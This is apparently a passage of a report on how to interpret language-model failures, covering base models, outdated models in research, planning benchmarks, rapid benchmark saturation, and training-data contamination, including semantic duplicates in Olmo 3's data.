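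### Models trained only to continue text

Developers first train a base model to continue text and then usually train it further to follow instructions. Many studies of reasoning have tested base models. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that failures of base models are poor evidence about reasoning because these models are not trained to give correct answers.

Textbooks sometimes give a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model might continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. That is a plausible continuation of the text, but a scoring program that reads only the letter will count it as an error.

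Their experiment used two kinds of prompt. The first was "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," for which "Sam made dinner" is a valid conclusion. The second changed the second premise to "Sam made dinner", from which it does not follow that Ann had lunch. A model can produce both conclusions without any logic by finding the name that has appeared only once and repeating the words that came after it.

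Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most of the models usually followed the pattern, whether or not the conclusion was valid. This makes their correct answers to the first kind of prompt weak evidence of logical ability and their wrong answers to the second kind weak evidence of a reasoning error. The experiment shows that the models' outputs fit the pattern, but not that the models used it internally. It also left out models trained to follow instructions, which might have made the same mistake.

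One objection is that developers often mix instructions and correct answers into the data for base models, which blurs the line between the two types of model. Another is that a base model's scores often predict how well it will do after further training. Chan and colleagues accept both points but reply that researchers must still show that a base model was attempting the task before they call its output a reasoning failure. This requirement resembles Harding and Sharadin's condition that a model must be "trying", and it applies to some of the best-known early failures. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports poor results on PlanBench for three models, two of which, GPT-3 and BLOOM, were base models. The third, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did best.

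### Old models in new papers

Gringras and Salahshoor audited the age of the models tested in published research. They collected 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to select 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. For each paper, they measured the gap between the best model tested and the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

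The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It grew by 4.07 points a year. Of the 12,643 papers from 2025 and 2026, 995 included no model better than GPT-3.5, although many of these mentioned only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers the researchers could read in full give the date of the evaluation. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and 3.83 when they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, it was only 3.52. Researchers who report the date may be more careful and also choose newer models, or the typical delay may be longer than 180 days. The gap was positive under every assumption, but 10.45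 points is not a precise measurement.

By one estimate, 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" rather than the models tested, and this has become more common. Only 21.2% of full texts about models with a reasoning mode state whether it was on. A reader of such a paper may learn that "AI" failed a medical test but be unable to find out whether the model was current or whether it reasoned before answering.

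Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they do not know how many conclusions would change with a newer model or a better setup. They point out that a study's conclusion can be correct even if the models it tested are far behind the best available. They suggest that cost and limited access may explain the choice of models, but they did not measure this. They had also expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference. The audit therefore does not justify dismissing a negative paper without checking what it tested.

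### What happened to "LLMs can't plan"

PlanBench reported a prominent failure, and newer models have since been given the same kind of test. Its best-known puzzles are Blocks World problems with three to five blocks. *PlanBench* (2022) concluded from early results that language models were "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change", though only "as of right now". Later papers made the claim more strongly, and "LLMs can't plan" became a slogan in their titles.

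By September 2024, the best model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary puzzles. No such model reached 5% on the Mystery version, which poses the same problems in disguised words. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a translation of those words, it still solved only 10%.

The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. It still solved 37.3% when random strings replaced the words, so its success did not depend entirely on having seen the Mystery wording in training. On 110 larger puzzles with 6 to 20 blocks, its score fell to 23.6%. It recognised only 27% of the unsolvable puzzles as unsolvable, and for most of the others it produced a plan that could not work.

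Models have since solved much larger problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, some with as many as 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table includes Scorpion Maidu, an ordinary planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

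| Solver | Tasks solved out of 360 | With random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

One attempt with one prompt is enough to show ability here, because a valid plan with hundreds of steps is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. GPT-3.5's zeros on the same single prompt are much weaker evidence of inability.

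Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped it solve them. It never recognised the other four, but it solved only seven fewer of those tasks than it had with the normal names.

Planning programs still have some advantages over language models. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16, and the program also did better at Sokoban. Planning programs are still much better at finding the shortest plan, and they use far less computing power. But Scorpion Maidu failed 126 of the 360 tasks with 30 minutes for each, and those failures don't show that planning programs are unable to plan.

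Whether these results refute the original claim depends on what counts as a language model. Valmeekam and colleagues put o1 in a new category, "large reasoning models", and maintained that older models could not plan robustly because they only retrieve approximate matches from their training. This report counts reasoning models as language models, and by that definition the claim that no language model can plan is false. The narrower claim, which excludes reasoning models, has held up better, since GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of the 360 tasks without tools.

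However, the older models had already done better when a program checked their proposed plans and rejected faulty ones. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, this setup had solved 82% of a sample of the ordinary block puzzles. The older models' failures therefore supported a claim only about what they could do alone.

### Two tests that models mastered quickly

FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. When Epoch launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5% (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which Latent Space also reported at the model's launch. Epoch had revised the problems by then, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the revisions can explain very little of a rise of more than 90 points.

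Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

A 5% score in July 2025 was accurate and useful information about that month's models, but it was almost worthless as a forecast for the following year. Anyone who took it as a limit on language models would have been proved wrong within 14 months.

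### A test that models still fail

Epoch also tests models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. People grade the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. When Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, tried this earlier, AI failed every task. Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, and the top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new group of six that included the two models then at the top of Epoch's index. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models reached the level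 of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data center.

This failure occurred in models that had nearly perfect scores on hard benchmarks, or in their close successors. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, but Fable averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A high benchmark score was not enough to predict how well a model would do this work.

However, the failure has lasted only a short time, and the best average score rose by 17 points between October and November, assuming the tasks and grading stayed the same. A pass mark can hide such progress, because a model that improves from 65% to 82% fails both times. Eleven tasks from one organisation are also a small sample of office work, and different tools or instructions might have produced better results.

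Some benchmarks have remained unsolved for longer. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) covers 52 benchmarks for which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had published results, and counts a benchmark as solved if any model scored at least 80%. Only two of the older benchmarks were still unsolved, and both tested video understanding. Visual perception also caused most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, so progress may be slower on visual tasks.

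### Why the record cannot predict the next failure

Many failures have disappeared, but that doesn't mean every new one will. Nobody has followed a random sample of published failures to see how many lasted, and there are several reasons the famous cases may not be typical.

Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often cover only what is easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. Math problems and planning puzzles are easy to grade because a program can check the answers. Developers also use such answers to train reasoning models, so failures on these problems may be easier to fix than most. Epoch's work tasks need human graders, which makes such tests expensive and therefore rare.

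Researchers also tend to choose problems that current models fail, as *Humanity's Last Exam* did. Some of those failures come from bad luck or a peculiarity of one model, so the next model may succeed without being much better overall. Publicity adds to the effect, since solving a famous problem usually gets more attention than failing it again.

Developers' reports have a different bias. Deveci and Ataman found that once a company's models score highly on a benchmark, the company tends to stop reporting results on it. The latest announcements therefore mostly cover tests that models have not yet mastered.

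Deveci and Ataman's count shows how hard it is to estimate the share of failures that last. Models had solved 27 of the 52 benchmarks. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024, so most were too new to count as lasting failures. Ten of the unsolved benchmarks dated from before 2025. Models had solved at most 27 from that period, so at least 10 of 37, or 27%, remained unsolved. These figures do not support the paper's statement that models had passed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025.

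It would be equally wrong to conclude that a failure is fundamental because it has outlasted others. Suppose that models overcome a random half of the remaining failures each year. After four years, one in 16 would be left, or about three out of 52. Those three would look unusually hard to overcome even though they were no different from the rest. A failure that persists is better evidence of a lasting limit if many people have tried to overcome it with strong models and varied setups. Epoch's work tasks have not yet had that much attention.

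## How training data changes the meaning of a failure

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or of equivalent material, in a model's training data. Researchers usually worry that it inflates scores, because a model can reproduce an answer from its training data without working it out. Training data also affects how much a failure shows, since a wrong answer is stronger evidence of inability if the data contained many similar problems than if it contained none. To find out how much a model relies on familiar material, researchers alter well-known problems and measure how far its score falls. The score usually falls, but memorisation is only one possible reason.

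### Problems a model has and has not practised

If a model fails at problems it has seen many times, lack of practice cannot explain the failure, so the case for inability is stronger. *When Words Change the Model* (Pellegrino and Mauro, 2025) gives a mild example. It tested three models on turning puzzles into formal specifications that a solving program could run. In the Social Golfers puzzle, golfers play in groups every week, no two may share a group more than once, and the schedule should last as many weeks as possible. Given the first half of the published description, GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all produced something very close to the second half, so they had probably seen it in training. Yet GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote specifications that did not try to make the schedule as long as possible. This is weak evidence of inability, because each model had only one attempt and reading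 a description is not the same as practising the task.

A model's failure at unfamiliar problems may show only that it lacked practice with them. In experiments by Shojaee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, typically making its first mistake after about four moves. River Crossing offers more choices at each step, but a solver still has far fewer sequences to search in the 11-move puzzle than in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that larger River Crossing puzzles are probably scarce on the web and were therefore rare in the models' training data.

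"The Illusion of Thinking" suggests that models may fail river-crossing puzzles with more than two pairs because examples are scarce online, but it does not count the examples. Scarcity explains failure at three pairs poorly, because three couples and a two-person boat make up the classic version of a very old puzzle, often called the jealous husbands problem. Tower of Hanoi may also be easier than river crossing because a solver can repeat one short routine. But if scarcity is the reason, the failure is weak evidence about what the same kind of model could do after more practice.

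A tester can check whether a model fails for lack of practice by putting worked examples in the prompt. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10. It got 38.6% right without examples and 88.4% right with 16. In base 8, four examples raised its score from 60.2% to 99.4%. Most of the original failures therefore did not show that GPT-4 was unable to add in these bases. The gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example, and Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the remaining gap in base 9.

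### When familiarity misleads

Practice on a well-known version of a problem can also make a model do worse on an altered one. In another of their tests, Wu and colleagues used compass directions to describe where objects stood in a room, then asked for the objects' coordinates. With north at the top, GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in 98% of cases. When the prompt turned the map upside down, it did so in only 9%, although it always gave the new directions correctly when asked only for those. Google's PaLM-2 did worse than GPT-4 on the ordinary map, at 84%, but much better on the upside-down one, at 91%.

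The upside-down task was therefore not too hard for language models in general. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that found larger models more likely to follow familiar text when a task contradicted it. They also suggest, more simply, that the two models may have had different training data. If GPT-4 was answering the familiar question instead of the one in the prompt, Harding and Sharadin would count many of its answers as attempts at a different task.

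Familiarity can also hide an inability by producing correct answers. Car Sequencing, another puzzle in Pellegrino and Mauro's study, asks for a production schedule for cars whose options are installed at stations with limited capacity. All three models specified it correctly. When the same puzzle was about knapsacks with accessories, all three failed because they treated the number of knapsacks required of each type as one overall total. A tester who used only the car version would have missed this weakness. The models did recognise some other puzzles after rewording. All three identified a Latin square (a grid in which each symbol appears once per row and column) when the prompt described it as a timetable for delivery drones.

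### Problems that have been published

Researchers who report a failure usually publish the problems, which developers may then include in the training data of later models. If a later model succeeds, it may have become more capable, or it may have memorised the published answers. Testing it on new problems from the same class can help distinguish the two. A model that solves those too has learned something more general, even if it did so by training on the published problems.

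Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tried to postpone the problem by keeping their test, GSM1k, private. They promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models scored 95%. They still had to send the questions to the companies whose models they tested, so they held back a few extra questions in case the others leaked.

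Math competitions provide new problems every year, but a lower score on a newer exam can be hard to interpret. The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had no clear advantage over ordinary models with the same token limit on the older MATH-500 problems. But they were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME.

One explanation is that the newer problems are harder and so need more reasoning. Another is that the older ones had leaked into the training data, which let the ordinary models solve them without much reasoning. In that case, the ordinary models had a weakness all along, and the leak hid it.

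Models did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while human contestants did better, which suggests that the 2024 problems were in the models' training data. But different students took the exam each year, and the exams have so few problems that one or two that happened to suit people better than models could change the comparison. Shojaee and colleagues left the question open and chose to test models on puzzles because they could control the difficulty.

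### Changing the rules

In principle, altering a problem avoids the need to know what was in the training data. The tester changes the names, numbers or rules but keeps the method of solution the same. A model with a general method should do equally well on both versions, and one that relies on memory should do worse. But the fall in the score combines several effects:

*drop = effect of lost familiarity + effect of added difficulty + chance*

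The two scores show only the total drop. To attribute it to memorisation, a tester needs other evidence that the new version is no harder and that the drop is not due to chance.

Wu and colleagues used this method on 11 kinds of task with four models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. They also asked a simple question about each new rule, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the model had understood it. The table gives some of GPT-4's results when they told it to think step by step.

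| Task | Change | Ordinary version | Altered version | Check question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program returns | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

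GPT-4 did barely better than guessing on the altered chess task, where guessing would score 50%. On most tasks, however, the models did better than chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general reasoning skill as well as habits tied to the usual rules.

The arithmetic results show why "memorisation" needs a careful definition. GPT-4 added four-digit numbers in base 10 correctly 83.4% of the time. It is unlikely to have memorised most of these sums, because four-digit numbers form 81 million pairs. It more likely had a method that worked well in base 10 and badly in other bases. In base 9, its score fell from 38.6% with two digits to 14.6% with four. Wu and colleagues interpret the much slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, but a lower error rate per digit would also slow the decline.

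They acknowledge that the altered tasks may be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. They suspect that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, but did not test this.

### Grade-school math

GSM8K is a set of about 8,000 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Since it is public and widely used, its questions could easily have entered later training data. Two studies from 2024 tested this in different ways.

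Zhang and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, which became GSM1k. They took unusual care to make the new set equally hard. They matched the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers, then ran three checks:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- People working for 15 minutes solved 4.07 old problems on average, or 4.36 new ones.
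- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, and so from before GSM8K's release, did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k, probably not because those problems were harder. Microsoft's Phi models and many of Mistral's models did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of GSM1k, so its inflated score on the old problems did not mean that it was unable to solve such problems.

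Direct contamination explains only part of the drop. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their published training data, yet did about as well on the new problems as on GSM8K itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some other developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 22 had lower average scores on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

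The strongest models' results gave little support for this. GPT-4o scored 95% on the original questions and 94.9% on the new versions, and o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%, but it still scored 94% on harder versions with two more conditions.

### How large the drop really is

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it worrying that scores varied between the 50 sets of questions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. But if a model has a 79.1% chance of solving each of 100 questions, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and Gemma2-9B's was 3.0. The variation is no larger than one would expect from a model that gets about a fifth of its answers wrong, though it does mean that the model solved some versions of a question and not others, as GPT-4 did with the Alice puzzle.

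The drop in the average is uncertain too. The original statistical test treated each model's score on the 100 GSM8K questions as exact, although a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argued for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. In a later version of the GSM-Symbolic paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the results are not statistically significant under that test's assumptions, which they do not share.

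Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, using a method that accounts for all 50 versions of a question coming from one template. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers on average, and when Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with calculation.

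A non-significant result does not prove there was no drop, especially with only 100 original questions. All the models in the repeat were small and are now old. But the study does show that different models failed for different reasons, which is a problem for any single explanation of why language models fail.

### When the altered problem asks something else

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on such questions and o1-preview scored 77.4%.

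The kiwi answer is clearly wrong, but another case is less clear. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves" and two muffins. The official answer ignores the donation, but o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items. A person might do the same, since people don't usually add a condition to a question unless it matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with an imagined student who understands math, but did not give the questions to real students.

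The same problem affects Pellegrino and Mauro's study, which covered ten standard puzzles and sudoku. The table shows how many of the 11 specifications were correct.

| Version of the puzzles | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| New setting | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| New setting and a distracting remark | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The distracting remarks lowered every model's score further, but some of them sound like real requirements. In the reworded Social Golfers puzzle, scientists form teams, and the coordinator "wants each team to be as interdisciplinary as possible". All three models included this in their specifications and lost the point. A human programmer might well have included it too. Pellegrino and Mauro concede that the rewordings may be ambiguous or harder than the originals. They also say they cannot tell whether the models were remembering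 or reasoning, because they could not see the training data.

A simpler alteration is to replace the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers". Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) tested 16 models this way in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*. To answer correctly, a model has to reject all the other options instead of picking the answer it associates with the question. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%, depending on the model, and fell least in recent models trained for reasoning.

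Several models scored below chance, which inability alone would not explain. A model that could not rule out any of four options would guess and be right about 25% of the time. To do worse, it must tend to avoid the right option, which here is "none of the others". *None of the Others* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, notes that this option is common in exams but usually wrong, so a model may have learned not to choose it. A tester could measure this tendency by adding the same option to questions where it is wrong.

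Other results from the 16 models do not fit simple memorisation of the questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found almost no difference between the English and Spanish versions, and the models did slightly better on private exam questions than on public ones. However, replacing the right answer lowered scores more on the public questions, and the researchers attribute this to partial contamination.

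### What human scores can settle

The most direct way to check that an altered problem is no harder than the original is to test people on both. Researchers did this in a dispute about letter puzzles such as "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" The altered puzzles use a reordered alphabet, which is given in the prompt.

*Response* (2023) reports that 121 students did about as well on altered puzzles as on ordinary ones, while GPT-3's accuracy on several types of puzzle fell below 10%. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), people scored higher on average than GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with every alphabet. The altered puzzles were not much harder for people, and critics concluded that the models had succeeded with the normal alphabet because those puzzles resembled their training data.

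But a change that is easy for people can still make a problem harder for a model for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to keep track of positions, and GPT-4 was bad at counting. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved the altered puzzles about as well as people when it could count by running code, and significantly worse when it could not. The human scores had ruled out the possibility that the altered puzzles were harder for everyone, but only the test with code showed that GPT-4's main difficulty was counting rather than analogies.

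## Whether anyone can know what a model was trained on

A model's failure is stronger evidence of inability if the model was trained on similar problems, so testers want to know what was in its training data. For most leading models, only the developers can look this up, and even they may miss text that restates a test problem in other words. Outsiders can search the training data of the few models whose developers publish it, or try to infer from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a particular text. These methods can sometimes confirm that a problem was in the training data but can rarely rule it out.

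### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information that a company might publish about its main model. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

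The average fell partly because the index changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some of the 100 items, raised the standard for others and scored four companies for the first time. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies had also scored poorly on training data in both earlier editions, so outsiders never knew much about it.

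Many developers let anyone download a model's parameters, but this does not reveal what the model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases and finds that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), which argues that such summaries leave important processes hidden. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its template as a "common minimal baseline". Developers have to list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Such a list might show that a developer used a programming website, but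 not whether the pages it collected included a particular test problem.

Test problems can also reach a developer when researchers test a closed model, because they send the problems to the company that runs it. Balloccu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items this way. The companies may not have trained on them, but outsiders cannot check.

### Searching for the same words

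Developers usually look for contamination by searching their data for passages that also occur in a test. OpenAI searched for matching sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

Searching for short sequences produces many false alarms, because unrelated texts share common phrases. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) examined documents set aside for testing from the Pile, a public training collection. In the average Wikipedia article set aside, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training part. For code from GitHub, the figure was 76.9%.

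A developer can reduce false alarms by giving more weight to rare phrases and comparing the answers as well as the questions. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a search for five-word sequences that does both.

Searching for long matching sequences misses test items that someone has reworded. One problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. One model's training data contained a function that did the same thing by a different method and had a differently worded description. A word search would probably miss it, but a model that had learned it could solve the exercise. A training text is a semantic duplicate of a test item if it is worded differently but learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. Translations can be semantic duplicates too, and *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*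 (2026) notes that searches for matching text don't easily catch them.

### Searching for the same meaning

An embedding model turns texts into vectors, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar vectors. A program can then find the training texts whose vectors are closest to that of each test problem, even if the wording differs. But two programming exercises about lists may have similar vectors and still need different solutions, so someone has to read the matches. Researchers often give this job to another language model, called the judge.

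In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Olmo 3, one of the few capable models whose developers publish the training data. They searched all the data from its later training stages, but their budget covered only a random 1% of the much larger data from the initial stage. For each test problem, they took the 100 closest matches from each of five datasets and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each match was a duplicate.

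Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

The researchers then applied published filters to the duplicates they had found. The table shows how many each would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates | MBPP duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-word sequences | 6.09% | 0.10% |
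| GPT-4's 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages may slightly understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and may have removed some of the duplicates that are easiest to catch. But the filters clearly miss most reworded material, since it was still in the data.

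Spiesberger and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds because the judge missed some duplicates. They checked 190 pairs by hand and found that it had missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem formed part of the other. But it also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs, and each problem appeared in up to 500 pairs. Even with an error rate of 1%, a problem with 500 unrelated pairs would have at least one false match 99% of the time. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of the false matches.

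False alarms cannot explain the MBPP result, because the judge accepted about 40% of a sample of close matches. The CodeForces result is less certain. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems. That figure rose to 75.9% as the researchers checked more matches for each problem, but each additional match also gave the judge another chance to make a mistake.

The definition of a duplicate also matters, since it includes training texts that pose a more general problem with the same solution method. MBPP contains exercises for beginners, so a huge collection of code probably includes a solution to each. A student who learned to flatten lists from a textbook would not be cheating by using that method in an exam.

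Proving that a model was never trained on a problem would be hard even with open data. The researchers searched a 1% sample of the initial data and found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries generated from logical outlines. If the full data contained m duplicates, a random 1% sample would miss all of them with probability 0.99^m. By the 95% standard used for zero successes, finding none is compatible with as many as 298 duplicates in the full data, even if the search missed nothing in the sample.

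More seriously, an ordinary search found that one of Olmo 3's later training datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. The team has since corrected this. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that they could find the error only because the data was public, and that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated.

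### How much duplicates raise scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies or reworded versions of half the problems in each test. They then tested it on the original problems from both halves, and on a related test that served as a control. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. MuSR and ZebraLogic had several kinds of rewording, and the table includes only one kind for each.

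| Test and training material | Practised half | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, new stories with the same solution | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, different Python solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

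On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries it had not been trained on as on those it had. It had learned something useful for the whole test, not just particular answers. Training on other texts that an embedding search rated close to the test problems did not produce this gain, so a similar topic was not enough.

Spiesberger and colleagues call such improvement "shallow generalization" when it extends to the rest of the test but not to related tests. Their evidence that it doesn't extend further is weak. The related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28% before the extra training, close to the 24% or so expected from guessing, so the model may have improved without its score rising. The related test for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions. The related test for MBPP was a much closer match, since both are programming tests. On that test, HumanEval, the score rose by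 11.7 points after training on reworded solutions.

Olmo 3's training data already included about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, which is another weakness of those results. In all three experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the training examples. Gains on MuSR were larger when those answers were better, so part of the improvement may come from learning how a stronger model reasons about murder mysteries.

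The researchers also tested what they considered a realistic amount of contamination. In their MBPP search, about 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to each test problem were duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 problems in one half of the test. After ten passes through this data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the *other* half than a copy trained on clean data. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

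The rate is realistic for beginners' programming exercises but may not be for murder mysteries, since the search found no natural duplicates of those. The researchers duplicated 125 problems at once, so 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries. The Olmo result also depends on the number of passes. After five passes, the two copies scored the same on the unpractised half, and part of the later gap arose because the clean copy's score fell.

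Despite these weaknesses, the experiments show that leaving a test's problems out of the training data does not prevent contamination if the model was trained on other problems of the same kind.

### Guessing from the model's outputs

When nobody outside the company can search the training data, researchers use membership inference, which tries to infer from the model itself whether it was trained on a text. A model may predict a text better if it was trained on it. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the text on average and classifies the text as training data if the result passes a threshold. Other tests correct for texts that are easy to predict anyway, for example by comparing the result with a second model's.

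Researchers usually report the AUC of such a test, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

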